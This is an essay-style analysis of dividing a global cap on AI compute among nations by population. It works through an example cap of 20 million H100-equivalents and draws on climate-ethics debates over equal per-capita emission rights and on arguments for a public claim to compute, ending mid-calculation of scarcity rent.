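# Dividing a Global Cap on AI Training Compute Among Nations by Population

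## What a compute cap is and how it could be divided by population

A cap on AI training compute is a limit on how much computation people may use to build artificial intelligence systems. If one cap covered the whole world, governments would have to decide how much each nation gets. One simple way is to divide it by population, so that a country with two percent of the world's people gets two percent of the compute. Some climate proposals divide the right to emit carbon dioxide this way. No government is known to have proposed such a scheme for compute, and no known treaty draft contains one. The parts of the scheme exist separately, in draft limits on the size of training runs, suggestions for restricting the world's supply of AI chips, and a design for tradable permits to use compute.

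### Training compute and the chips behind it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the total depends on factors such as the number of weights, the volume of data and how many times the developer reuses that data.

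FLOP/s looks almost the same and means something else: the number of steps per second, which is the speed of the hardware and not the size of the job. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, keeps the two apart as "total operations" and "hardware capacity", and they relate as distance does to speed. By Barnett's conversion an H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 operations per second. A job of 10^24 FLOP would therefore occupy one H100 for about 32 years, or a thousand of them for about twelve days. (Real jobs take longer, since chips seldom reach their rated speed.)

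Some people want to limit training compute because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Sastry and colleagues describe general performance as improving predictably as developers use more compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse among the dangers of increasingly capable models, and would therefore restrict the scale of training. Capability also depends on training methods. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took the whole of a fixed cap to train would need only about a ninth of it two years later.

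Compute is still the easiest ingredient to limit, because it comes from physical objects. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. Sastry and colleagues explain how chips differ. A large training cluster is hard to hide because it holds thousands of specialised chips and draws megawatts of power. Whoever has the chips can stop others from using them. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their specifications. Very few firms can make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines that chip factories need, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory.

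The count would be incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

For dividing compute, the fact that users can't share the same computing power at the same time matters at least as much as visibility. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can have that computing power, so compute can be divided into shares. This isn't true of a training algorithm, which every country can use at once.

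### A limit on each run and a limit on the total

Writers use the phrase "compute cap" for two different rules. A run-size limit bans any training run above a set number of FLOP but doesn't limit the number of smaller runs. An aggregate cap limits the world's total compute.

Most proposals called compute caps limit the size of individual training runs. *Taking control* (2023) recommends a "global compute cap" of 10^24 FLOP, but the figure applies to each AI system separately. The cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also applies to each system, despite the title.

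Suppose two countries are subject to a run-size limit of 10^24 FLOP. One trains a single model at the limit, and the other trains a thousand such models. Both comply, although the second has used a thousand times as much compute. The first may still train as many models as its chips and money allow, because the rule sets no total to divide between them. Under an aggregate cap, the second country's thousand runs would leave less compute for other countries.

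Barnett discusses an intermediate arrangement in which each researcher or developer gets a budget, such as 10^21 FLOP per month, or five H100s. These budgets cap the world's total compute only if the number of budget-holders stays fixed. If anyone can get another budget by founding another laboratory, the total can grow indefinitely. Nations are a better unit in this respect because new ones rarely appear.

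The nearest thing to an aggregate cap in the literature is probably the "compute quota" that Sastry and colleagues consider, a legal limit on how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year. It would limit yearly additions to the world's stock of compute, but not the existing stock. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also include caps on chip production. Sastry and colleagues expect a quota to raise prices and to hurt most those who already struggle to afford compute. On its own, they add, a quota would give a government no way to choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. They also describe a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the newest chips and sell or lease them at a chosen pace. The reserve's operators could choose the buyers but would need a principle for choosing, and division by population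 is one candidate.

### The formula and the example cap

Write C for the aggregate cap, p_i for the population of nation i, and P for the population of the world. Then:

share of nation i = C × p_i / P

The result is the nation's per-capita share. If the national populations add up to P, the shares add up to C. The formula uses only the nation's population, not its income, electricity supply, research record or the number of chips already in the country.

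Calculating C requires adding up chips of very different speeds. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates it in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications on paper, and real performance can differ. If a treaty used this unit, two nations with equal shares could therefore end up with hardware that performs somewhat differently in practice.

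The example cap here is 20 million H100-equivalents, a round figure near the world stock at the end of 2025. It comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts cumulative sales at roughly that level. The stock of running chips was smaller, at about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months after sale and about 12 million if it takes six. Stanford HAI gives 17.1 million, based on an earlier snapshot of the data.

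For P, Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces the United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people on July 1, 2026. The calculation is then short:

20,000,000 / 8,300,000,000 ≈ 0.0024 H100-equivalents per person

That is about 2,400 H100-equivalents per million people, or one chip for about 415 people. If those people took turns, each would have the chip for roughly three and a half minutes a day. Small differences in the world population estimate hardly change this ratio. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for the same month, which would mean one chip for 410 people.

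A country of ten million people would get about 24,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, set the size record in September 2024 with about 100,000. A country would need some 41 million people to be entitled to that many. By June 2025 the record was 300,000, the share of a country of about 125 million.

These shares are small compared with the largest data centres, but not trivial. A country with one million people would have 2,400 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about five days at full rated speed. It could therefore train a model at the ceiling in *Taking control* several times a month without exceeding its share.

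The example cap reflects the stock of chips at one date, and the stock has grown since. Epoch AI estimated in autumn 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter was doubling about every nine months. In May, it had suggested that the world's total would roughly triple during 2026, as it did in 2025. If so, a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents that took effect at the end of 2026 would allow only about a third of the chips in existence, and many owners would have to switch machines off. Raising the cap would increase every nation's allowance in the same proportion, leaving its percentage of the total unchanged. With C at 60 million, a nation would get about 7,200 H100-equivalents per million people.

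### Entitlements, chips and uses

The formula gives each nation an entitlement, which is permission to hold or use a set amount of compute under the cap. It does not supply the chips. A country of ten million people with no AI chips would be entitled to 24,000 H100-equivalents but would have none to use until it bought or rented some. A country of the same size that already had 100,000 would be 76,000 over its entitlement. It would have to turn the excess chips off, send them abroad or, if the agreement allowed trade, acquire unused entitlement from other nations.

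*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) makes the same separation. It borrows the design of carbon markets and proposes "AI Allowances", which are permissions distinct from the hardware. The proposal does not address nations or populations, but it shows what the tradable unit might look like.

Sastry and colleagues note that most people who use AI chips do not own them and pay a cloud company for access, often across a border. The formula does not specify which country's entitlement these rented chips count against. Suppose a firm in one country rents 10,000 chips located in another. If the agreement counts chips by location, the host country uses up its entitlement on foreign customers' work. If it counts them by user, a country with no data centres could still use its entitlement by renting abroad. For a country with few data centres, the choice could matter more than a modest change in C.

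Another difficulty is that the same chips are used both to train models and to run them. Running a finished model, to answer questions or write code, is called inference. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute, for instance, covers research, training and inference together. A cap on training alone therefore needs a rule for distinguishing training from other uses.

Larsen and Dean (2026) make the most concrete attempt at such a rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, though they wrote it for companies, not nations. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, estimate how much hardware sat idle, and publish the breakdown for an outside auditor to verify. In their illustration, capabilities research uses 64 percent of the compute and serving customers uses 19 percent. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that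 there are many edge cases. One arises when a company answers customers' questions and then trains its next model on the answers. Another is reinforcement learning, where a model attempts practice problems repeatedly and is trained on the results, so running the model is part of training it.

There are some outward signs of what a cluster is used for. Sastry and colleagues observe that clusters serving customers need constant internet traffic, while training clusters typically read data stored on site. But traffic would hardly identify reinforcement learning, which can happen entirely inside one building.

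*AI Cap-and-Trade* would instead cap only inference for consumers, on the grounds that a limit on all FLOP would be too harsh on research. This cap would also require a way to distinguish training from inference.

The example cap avoids the problem by counting every AI chip, whatever its use, which is much easier to check. The 20 million is therefore a ceiling on the hardware available for training, and the cap restricts ordinary use of AI as well as the training that people worry about. A cap on training alone would yield smaller shares. If training took half of the world's chips, for example, the same calculation would give about 1,200 H100-equivalents per million people, and inference would not be capped.

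Dividing the cap is easy arithmetic once somebody has fixed C, the populations and the rules for counting. Judging whether the scheme is a good one means answering three more questions. Do people have any claim to compute, given that companies designed, made and paid for the chips? What would a share be worth to a country that may lack the electricity, money or engineers to use it? Would governments agree to equal shares, especially those that stand to lose by them?

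## Equal emission rights per person in climate policy

The idea of dividing a global limit equally per person comes from climate policy, where people have debated it since about 1990. Greenhouse gases trap heat, and the Earth can absorb only so much of them before the climate changes dangerously. Defenders of equal shares would divide the world's remaining allowable emissions among countries by population, the same formula proposed for compute. No climate treaty allocates emissions this way, but some philosophers have explained why a person might have a right to an equal part of a limited resource, and others have found many faults in their reasoning. Both the reasoning and the objections matter when applying the idea to another good.

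### Where the idea comes from

Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, environmentalists at the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, made the best-known early case for equal emission rights per person in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They were responding to figures from the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, that ranked India, China and Brazil among the largest contributors to global warming. Oceans, soils and plants absorb much of what people emit, so the ranking depends on how credit for that absorption is divided among countries. The institute had in effect divided it in proportion to emissions, so the largest emitters received the most credit. Agarwal and Narain divided it by population instead, which eliminated most of India's calculated contribution. In a later essay, quoted in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial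 Claims* (Mathie 2022), Agarwal called the atmosphere "a common property resource to which every human being has an equal right".

Michael Grubb, a British researcher on energy policy, had already written in 1990 that every human has an equal right to use the atmosphere. As Mathie points out, Grubb treated this as a basic moral principle and did not derive it from anything else. The philosopher Peter Singer brought the idea to a wider public in *One World* (2002), and thought it self-evidently fair, at least as a starting point. Singer would also have ignored past emissions, for a practical reason: countries might find it easier to agree if nobody reopened the past. (Singer saw, too, that the scheme needs a fixed year for counting people.)

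*Just Emissions* (Caney 2012) reports a 2009 estimate by Myles Allen, David Frame and other scientists that people could emit just under half a trillion more tonnes of carbon and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Divided equally among today's 8.3 billion people, that would be a one-time allowance of about 60 tonnes each. People have emitted much of that carbon since 2009.

Caney describes several versions of the equal-shares view, which differ on whether individuals or states hold the right and on how to treat past emissions. If individuals hold the right, a government is only looking after its citizens' shares, and it would wrong them by selling the shares and keeping the money. Some writers would disregard past emissions, while others would deduct them from a country's future share. A third group, following the campaigner Aubrey Meyer, would let high emitters keep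 larger shares for a time and converge gradually on equality.

### The common-resource argument

The usual justification for equal shares is the common-resource argument: what nobody made belongs to everyone equally. For emissions it has five steps.

1. Whoever emits greenhouse gases uses up part of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb them.
2. Nobody made this capacity.
3. It is scarce. What one person uses is no longer there for others, and people want more of it than there is.
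4. No one has a stronger claim to it than anyone else.
5. So each person has a right to use an equal part of it, and therefore to emit an equal amount.

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome gives a short version of the argument for equal emission rights. He finds it obvious that "no one in the world has a stronger claim to this resource" than anyone else, and infers that people should divide it equally. Torpman (2020) quotes this passage in *Isolationism and the equal per capita view*.

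The third step draws on political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on commons, which are resources open to many users. In Mathie's account, a global commons has two features: one user's consumption leaves less for the rest, and it is very hard to keep anyone out. The air has both, because nobody can fence it off and a factory in one country uses up capacity to absorb emissions that a farmer in another might have wanted.

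The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Steve Vanderheiden, whose *Atmospheric Justice* (2008) is one of the fuller defences, admits that the case is largely negative, with equality as the default because nobody has produced a good reason for a larger share. He supports this with an argument that Charles Beitz made in 1979. John Rawls had held that people owe their natural talents to luck and that society may redistribute the advantages these bring. Beitz replied that luck also decides which countries sit on oil or copper, and that the case for sharing these resources is stronger because they are not part of a person, as talents are. Governments that own oil fields would resist this conclusion, but Vanderheiden avoids the dispute by applying Beitz's principle only to resources outside every country's borders, such as the atmosphere.

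Mathie doubts that Vanderheiden's argument adds much to calling the principle self-evident, since Vanderheiden still has to assert that nobody has a valid claim to more. Equal shares are also only the default until somebody produces such a claim. Critics have offered several, including that some people need to emit more than others and that some countries contain the forests that absorb everyone's carbon.

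### The isolation objection

Simon Caney's objection is more radical. He defends equality between people worldwide but thinks it is a mistake to apply it to a single good in isolation. Egalitarian philosophers disagree about whether people should be equal in welfare, resources, or what they are able to do with their lives, but all of them mean a person's whole situation, which Caney calls the "total package". A person with a small emission allowance and a good income may be no worse off than one with a large allowance and a poor income. If so, there is no reason of justice to fix the allowance separately from other goods, whether equally or in any other proportion.

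Caney then argues that the common-resource argument does not lead to equal emission rights. Deep-seabed minerals, open-ocean fish, the radio spectrum and geostationary orbits are also unmade and lie outside national borders. If everyone has an equal claim to unmade things, everyone should get an equal share of their combined value. A country with few emission rights and a large portion of the seabed would then have no complaint. As far as I can tell from the published replies, nobody has answered Caney by identifying what sets the atmosphere apart from these other resources.

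People insist on equal shares of some goods, regardless of what else each person has. The economist James Tobin called this specific egalitarianism. Votes are the clearest case, since a rich citizen doesn't get fewer votes to offset their wealth. Caney accepts this example but denies that emissions are like votes. Equal votes express people's equal standing as citizens, whereas permission to emit carbon dioxide, like a larger house or a restaurant meal, does not.

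Caney adds that people want emissions only for what they bring, such as heat, food and transport. Suppose one person may emit a tonne a year and another only three quarters of a tonne, but the second has more efficient equipment and gets just as much energy. Someone who believes in equal emissions has to say the second person has lost out, which Caney finds very odd. Solar panels or a hydroelectric dam could make up the difference just as well. People also need different amounts of energy, since some live in colder places or depend on electric medical equipment.

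Eric Posner and David Weisbach make a related objection in *Climate Change Justice* (2010), based on costs and benefits. Torpman quotes their observation that the benefits of cutting emissions vary with a country's exposure to rising seas, its dependence on farming and other factors. Two countries with equal permits per person could therefore fare very differently under the same treaty. Posner and Weisbach also note that some poor countries have high emissions per person, and that equal shares would hurt them.

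### Replies to the isolation objection

Torpman first answers that some emissions have no substitute. Growing food and moving water cause emissions, and nobody can live a minimally decent life without causing some. This is true for now, but it supports guaranteeing everyone a minimum, not equal shares above it. Torpman concedes that opponents could still defend only a guaranteed minimum, and claims only that substitution is no reason to oppose treating emissions separately.

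The better reply is that even if justice is about the total package, it doesn't follow that governments should use emission permits to equalize it. They would have to know what everyone already has, what everyone needs, and how well each person can turn emissions into a better life. It would be simpler to divide the permits equally and use taxes to deal with the remaining inequalities. Torpman describes equal shares as a "local" principle, which settles one question and leaves others to other rules, such as making polluters pay for damage. Posner and Weisbach partly agree, since they too think a climate treaty is unlikely to be the best way to redistribute wealth.

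Dividing emission permits equally per person works better within a country than between countries. A national government that hands out equal permits can then tax the rich to reduce the inequalities that remain, but there is no global treasury to do the same. If nobody corrects those inequalities, countries are left with only their share of permits.

Torpman relies on permit trading to address unequal needs, arguing that Canadians, who need more heating than most people, are rich enough to buy extra permits. Bangladeshis, who emit about half a tonne each a year, would have permits to spare, and still more if past emissions counted, and could sell them to pay for what they lack. But Caney credits Broome and Andrew Williams with the point that handing out fully tradable permits amounts to handing out money, and few people believe that a head count alone should decide who gets money. Trade therefore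 helps people with unusual needs but weakens the case for distributing permits by a different principle from money.

McLaughlin (2024) offers a newer defence, based on blame, in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*. McLaughlin observes that many arguments about who should pay for climate change share a structure: there is a limit on the use of a resource, each party has a fair share within that limit, and a party that exceeds its share is liable for some of the resulting costs. If, as Caney holds, it makes no sense to speak of a fair share of emissions, nobody can say that the early industrial countries used too much, which is what Agarwal and Narain wanted to say. McLaughlin also finds that Caney's earlier work on historical responsibility relied on people's "fair" shares.

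This is a problem for Caney's position, because the belief that rich countries have overused the atmosphere is widespread and hard to give up. The debate therefore needs some benchmark for overuse. Equality is the most obvious one, but a benchmark based on need could in principle also identify overuse, and McLaughlin does not fully defend equal shares.

### Who owns the forests and soils?

None of these disputes concerns the first step of the common-resource argument, but Megan Blomfield challenges it. In an article for the University of Bristol's *Sharing the world's natural resources*, she explains that carbon dioxide is absorbed by oceans, soils and vegetation, known as sinks, rather than by the atmosphere. The open ocean may well be a commons, but soils and forests lie mostly inside national borders, and a country may think it has a better claim to its own forest than anyone else.

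Brazil could therefore ask for a larger allowance per person because it contains much of the Amazon rainforest, and Blomfield thinks international law would support the request. Brazil and India would also give up income by keeping their forests, since land under trees can't grow fuel crops or hold solar panels, while the whole world would share the benefits equally.

Blomfield argues that a defender of equal emissions must first take a position on who owns natural resources in general, which Vanderheiden had hoped to avoid. She is not defending national ownership. Her later book, according to the University of Sheffield's *Megan Blomfield publishes new book*, rejects both state sovereignty over resources and their division into equal shares.

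Mathie replies by examining five grounds on which a country might claim its carbon sinks. Two of them rest on a people's bond with its land, since communities shape their forests and the forests become part of who they are. Building on work by Chris Armstrong, Mathie answers that people are attached to the trees, not to the trees' capacity to absorb gas. Forests already absorb foreign emissions, and nobody thinks this violates the bond. Soils hold at least twice as much carbon as the atmosphere and can reach eight metres down, where attachment is less plausible. Such bonds also do not follow national borders. A Hungarian who has volunteered in the Peruvian Amazon for thirty years may have a closer tie to the forest than someone who grew up in São Paulo.

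A country might instead say that it has earned its sinks by planting or protecting them. Armstrong answers that the present inhabitants didn't plant most of the world's forests, and that nobody knows their original extent. Mathie adds that the chance to earn emission rights would depend on luck. A musician from Qatar who wanted to offset the flights of a world tour would have almost no forest at home to improve. This seems right, but it leaves open Blomfield's question about cost. A country that gives up income to keep a forest standing has a case for payment. Mathie accepts this, but would prefer that the payment not take the form of emission rights.

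Another ground is consistency. Countries have long kept the proceeds from their own oil and coal, so it looks unfair to declare forests common property just when they become valuable. Mathie responds that consistency could equally require countries to share the oil, or to compensate those who missed out on it.

The remaining ground is self-determination, because a state needs some control over its resources to run decent institutions. Mathie points out that many states with large forests already run such institutions while emitting less than an equal share. Mathie also warns that extra rights for forested countries would leave less for high emitters with few forests, which might then refuse to take part. Qatar has the highest emissions per head in the world and hardly any forest, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo has the lowest and a great deal of forest. If high emitters did refuse,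 the resulting failure to limit warming could threaten the self-determination of vulnerable states more than the loss of their sinks would. But this argument concerns what powerful countries will accept, and Qatar would object to equal shares too. Mathie acknowledges that the argument doesn't favour equal shares in particular.

On balance, Mathie weakens the national claims without removing the difficulty that Blomfield found. A defender who wants to share sinks equally on principle has to return to Beitz's original and much broader view that countries have no special right to the resources in their territory, including oil and copper as well as forests. Mathie calls this option attractive perhaps only as a last resort, since much of the appeal of equal shares lay in their simplicity. A narrower principle might be possible, because countries can share a forest's absorbing capacity without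 anyone crossing a border or removing anything, which isn't true of a diamond mine. Mathie suggests this distinction but does not develop it.

### Permits as a way to help the poor

Many people favor equal shares because they would help poor countries, which generally emit little per head and so would have permits to sell. Rich countries would have to buy permits or cut their emissions. In *Justice and Climate Change*, the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein largely reject this argument. They grant that equal shares would bring poor people much greater benefits than permits based on existing emissions, but they consider equal shares far inferior to a policy designed directly around whatever justice requires.

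The per capita formula ignores income. Two countries of fifty million people would receive identical allocations even if one were ten times as rich as the other, and a large middle-income country would receive far more than a small, very poor one. The formula also doesn't require governments to pass the proceeds on to their poorest citizens. Posner and Sunstein would prefer to give poor nations, or poor people within them, help in adapting to climate change.

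Posner and Sunstein (2009), in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?*, also ask whether countries would accept such an allocation. They argue that any system has to balance welfare and fairness against feasibility, that equal shares do this badly, and that insisting on them might make a treaty impossible. Margalioth and Rudich (2013), in *Close Examination of the Principle of Global Per-Capita Allocation*, expect that rich countries would have to transfer hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly much more, and that this demand would doom negotiations. Torpman replies that the principle does not require transfers, because a rich country could cut its own emissions, or supply clean technology to a poorer one and count the resulting reduction. Either would still cost money, so the reply changes who receives the payment more than it changes the burden.

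Rich countries may refuse to fund Posner and Sunstein's own alternative, well-aimed aid, just as they may refuse to adopt permits handed out by population. Such aid would surely help the poor more than the permits would, if donors provided it. But Posner and Weisbach, who continue the same line of criticism, remark that states have shown no inclination to negotiate a multilateral treaty on foreign aid. A poor country with a legal right to surplus permits would at least not have to ask donors for help every year.

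The welfare critique also doesn't work against anyone who accepts the common-resource argument. If people have a right to an equal part of the atmosphere's capacity, a government can't withhold it on the grounds that aid would do them more good, just as an employer can't withhold wages and give the money to a better cause. The critique does succeed against those who defend equal shares as a way to reduce poverty, but anyone who defends them as a right has to rely on the common-resource argument.

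### Conditions for extending the argument to other goods

The common-resource argument depends on particular facts about emissions. Someone who wants to use it for another good can check three of them.

1. Nobody made the good. A maker would have an obvious claim to more than an equal part, and equality would no longer be the default. AI chips, which companies design, manufacture and sell, are in trouble here at once.
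2. People share it. It lies outside anyone's property or territory, and one person's use leaves less for the rest. Carbon sinks meet this condition only in part, because many of them lie within national borders.
3. Everyone needs it for ordinary life, and other goods can't readily take its place. Otherwise a person with a small share and plenty of substitutes has little to complain about.

Few goods meet all three conditions. Everyone needs grain, but it doesn't qualify because farmers grow it. Nobody made satellite orbits and no country owns them, but hardly anyone needs an orbit; people need the weather forecasts and television signals that satellites provide. Emissions meet the third condition, universal need, only as long as heating, farming and transport depend on them.

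## Universal basic compute, and whether people have a claim to compute

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, one of the largest users of AI chips, discussed universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. He wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute". Each person would get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, Altman adds that people would get "not dollars" but ownership of part of the productivity. The technology site TechSpot pointed out that he gave no further detail, such as how large the slice would be or who would pay for it.

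Altman returned to the idea more cautiously in the February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. Altman wrote that OpenAI was open to strange-sounding ideas such as a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but that making AI as cheap as possible might have the same effect. The essay estimates that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. By the spring of 2026 Altman had lost some faith in cash payments. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes Altman as now favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". That April OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper. Angelo (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it proposed moving taxes from labour to capital, and according to Weeks it also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

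None of this would divide a global cap. Altman was talking about one company's compute, mainly for running a finished model, and would give it to individuals without limiting the world's total. He also didn't claim that anyone has a right to it. A company can stop giving its product away whenever it likes, and Weeks objects that depending on such a gift makes people customers when they should be citizens. A treaty that took compute from some countries and assigned it to others would need a stronger justification than generosity. There are at least four possible justifications: that compute resembles a natural resource, that everyone helped to create it, that everyone needs it, and that the cap itself creates something nobody owned before.

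### Compute as a natural resource

*Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review article about American limits on chip exports, compares AI infrastructure to a critical natural resource. It concedes that people made the infrastructure, but argues that access to computing power and models is becoming as important to an economy as access to energy, water or trade routes. It also argues that countries should distribute such a basic input fairly because their economies depend on one another.

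This comparison is about how much people depend on compute, whereas the common-resource argument for emissions relied on the absence of prior claims. Chips are subject to many prior claims. Nvidia's engineers designed the chip, a factory in Taiwan made it and a cloud company bought it, and each has a better claim to it than a stranger does, or had one until it was paid. Electricity is at least as important as compute, yet few people conclude that everyone owns an equal share of every power station. The article recommends only restraint in export controls and more regional cooperation.

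An argument for a claim to compute could start with the copper and rare earths in the chip, which nobody made. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, trace this idea to Thomas Paine, who held in 1797 that the uncultivated earth is everyone's common property. Modern philosophers such as Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne defend a global trust that would collect payment from those who use up natural resources. But such a trust would charge for the copper in washing machines as well as in data centres. Most of the price of an AI chip pays for design and fabrication, so the charge would be small, and it would give people a claim to money from mining rather than to compute.

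A producer's ownership rights have limits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that ownership obliges everyone else to leave the property alone, and that it is hard to explain how one person's invention could impose that duty on billions of others. They also note that Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the interests of authors and inventors while giving everyone a right to share in the benefits of science. On their view, society owes makers a fair return, possibly a large one, but makers have no right to keep all of the benefit. This is enough to justify taxing chip companies but not equal division, because makers still have a stronger claim than strangers do.

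In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues for treating training compute as a commons anyway, on political grounds. If citizens increasingly think with the help of AI, what they can contribute to politics depends on which models they can run, and a few companies shouldn't decide that. This seems a decent argument for public data centres, and Lovén mentions existing European and American programmes of that kind. But people can govern something jointly without each being entitled to an equal share, as when a town's residents control its water supply through the council but use very different amounts.

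### Joint contribution

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that companies could not have made AI alone, in what they call the Tree of Knowledge argument. AI depends on ideas that people accumulated over centuries, such as the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole, and the argument holds that those who draw on these ideas ought to give something back. Today AI also depends on miners who dig up rare earths, teachers who educate the workforce, taxpayers who fund research and roads, and everybody whose writing ended up in the training data. Companies pay wages and taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments cover what everyone contributed.

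Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, denied that receiving a benefit creates a debt. If your neighbours broadcast entertainment to the street over a loudspeaker, they can't demand a day's work from you because you enjoyed it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike the listener, seek out public knowledge, process it on an industrial scale and sell the result. I think this reply works, at least against a company that collected the material deliberately.

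Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, observes that one person's data are practically worthless, and that most users of services that help people sell their data earn between $5 and $15 a month. Paying people individually would therefore disappoint nearly everyone. Furendal prefers to treat the data as a "digital commons" that companies have enclosed, as landowners once fenced off common land. A sceptic would object that copying the internet, unlike fencing off land, leaves it available to others. On this view, an AI company resembles the builder of a hydroelectric plant, who owns the electricity but leaves the water for others to use. Furendal answers that later companies will have worse data, because the early ones have already used most of the good human writing and AI-generated text is filling up the web. Even if Furendal is right, the argument shows only that companies owe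 compensation, as Furendal accepts. A basic income or a capital grant could provide it without changing who owns the technology.

The more serious problem for equal division is that people contributed unequally. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote John Broome's principle that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones. A programmer who spent ten years answering questions on a public forum gave AI developers more than someone who has never been online, and two billion people still lack internet access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that nobody can measure all these contributions, so the best practical course is to ensure that everyone benefits. That may be so, but they leave open whether everyone should benefit equally. Some differences in contribution are also quite easy to see, even if nobody can measure them exactly.

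The argument also doesn't show that people are owed compute in particular. The public's writing went into the models, but the chips would have been much the same without it. A tax on AI profits, paid out to the contributors, would settle the debt without giving anyone computing time.

### Need

In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the British writer O'Malley (2026) describes reaching the usage limit on a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription and sometimes having to wait hours or even days to use it again. Five times as much use would cost $100 a month. O'Malley finds this merely annoying, but worries about poorer people if AI assistants become as hard to live without as smartphones. An assistant might manage someone's money or argue with a government office about their benefits, and people who could afford more compute would get more done.

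Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, expect access to AI to shrink as demand outruns energy and network capacity. They imagine 1.47 billion smartphone users whose apps each make up to 60 AI requests per second, or 88 billion per second in total. Sixty per second is very high, so this is better read as a peak than as a forecast. They conclude that access to AI outputs should become a legal right, much as public libraries give people access to books regardless of income.

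Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, more carefully, that a person has a right to a technology if it is necessary, or at least the best feasible way, to secure something like health or education. They don't think AI meets the stricter test of necessity for most uses yet. It could later, because what counts as a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology of the time.

But they also find that a claim based on need ends once the need is met. If everyone has enough, nobody can object on this ground that someone else has a thousand times more. Need therefore supports only a guaranteed minimum, as it did for emissions. The need is also for the use of AI models rather than for permission to train them. A farmer who wants a vaccine leaflet translated needs a few seconds of inference on a model that someone has already trained. Permitting the farmer's government to train another model is at best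 a roundabout way to provide that. A cap that counts every AI chip, as the example cap does, could also make the translation more expensive. Someone who cares mainly about need should probably want ordinary use exempted from the cap or subsidised.

The phrase "right to AI" can hide this difference. According to Weeks, OpenAI's policy paper uses it to mean access to AI comparable to access to electricity and the internet. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean a right to take part in governing AI, for example through local councils and public audits. Equality fits this second meaning more naturally, because a say in a collective decision is like a vote, and people can have an equal say over AI while using very unequal amounts of it.

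### The cap itself

The claims discussed so far are to chips or to the models that run on them. A cap would create permits to use compute, and people may have a better claim to those. Today, chip owners generally don't need a permit under a global cap to run their chips, so nobody would pay for one. If governments agreed on a binding cap, permits would become scarce and therefore valuable. The value created by this scarcity is called scarcity rent.

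Suppose ten customers each want one hour on a chip. One would pay at most $10, the next $9, and so on down to $1. An hour costs $2 to supply, with $1.50 going towards the price of the chip and $0.50 towards electricity and upkeep. Without a cap, competition keeps the price at about $2, and nine of the ten customers buy.

If a treaty then allows only six hours, the price can rise to $5, the most the sixth customer will pay. An hour still costs $2 to supply, so the other $3 is scarcity rent, or $18 for the six hours. This rent exists because the treaty limits supply, and nobody earned it by designing a better chip.

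Whoever holds the permissions can collect this $18. If chip owners receive them free, they sell six hours at $5 an hour and keep the $18 as rent. If the treaty gives the permissions to the public, chip owners have to buy them, and the $18 goes to the public. Customers pay $5 an hour either way. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes letting companies save leftover allowances or sell them to one another, so companies that got their allowances free would keep the rent.

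At the scale of the example cap the sums become large. If the rent were also $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent (an invented figure), then:

20,000,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $526 billion a year

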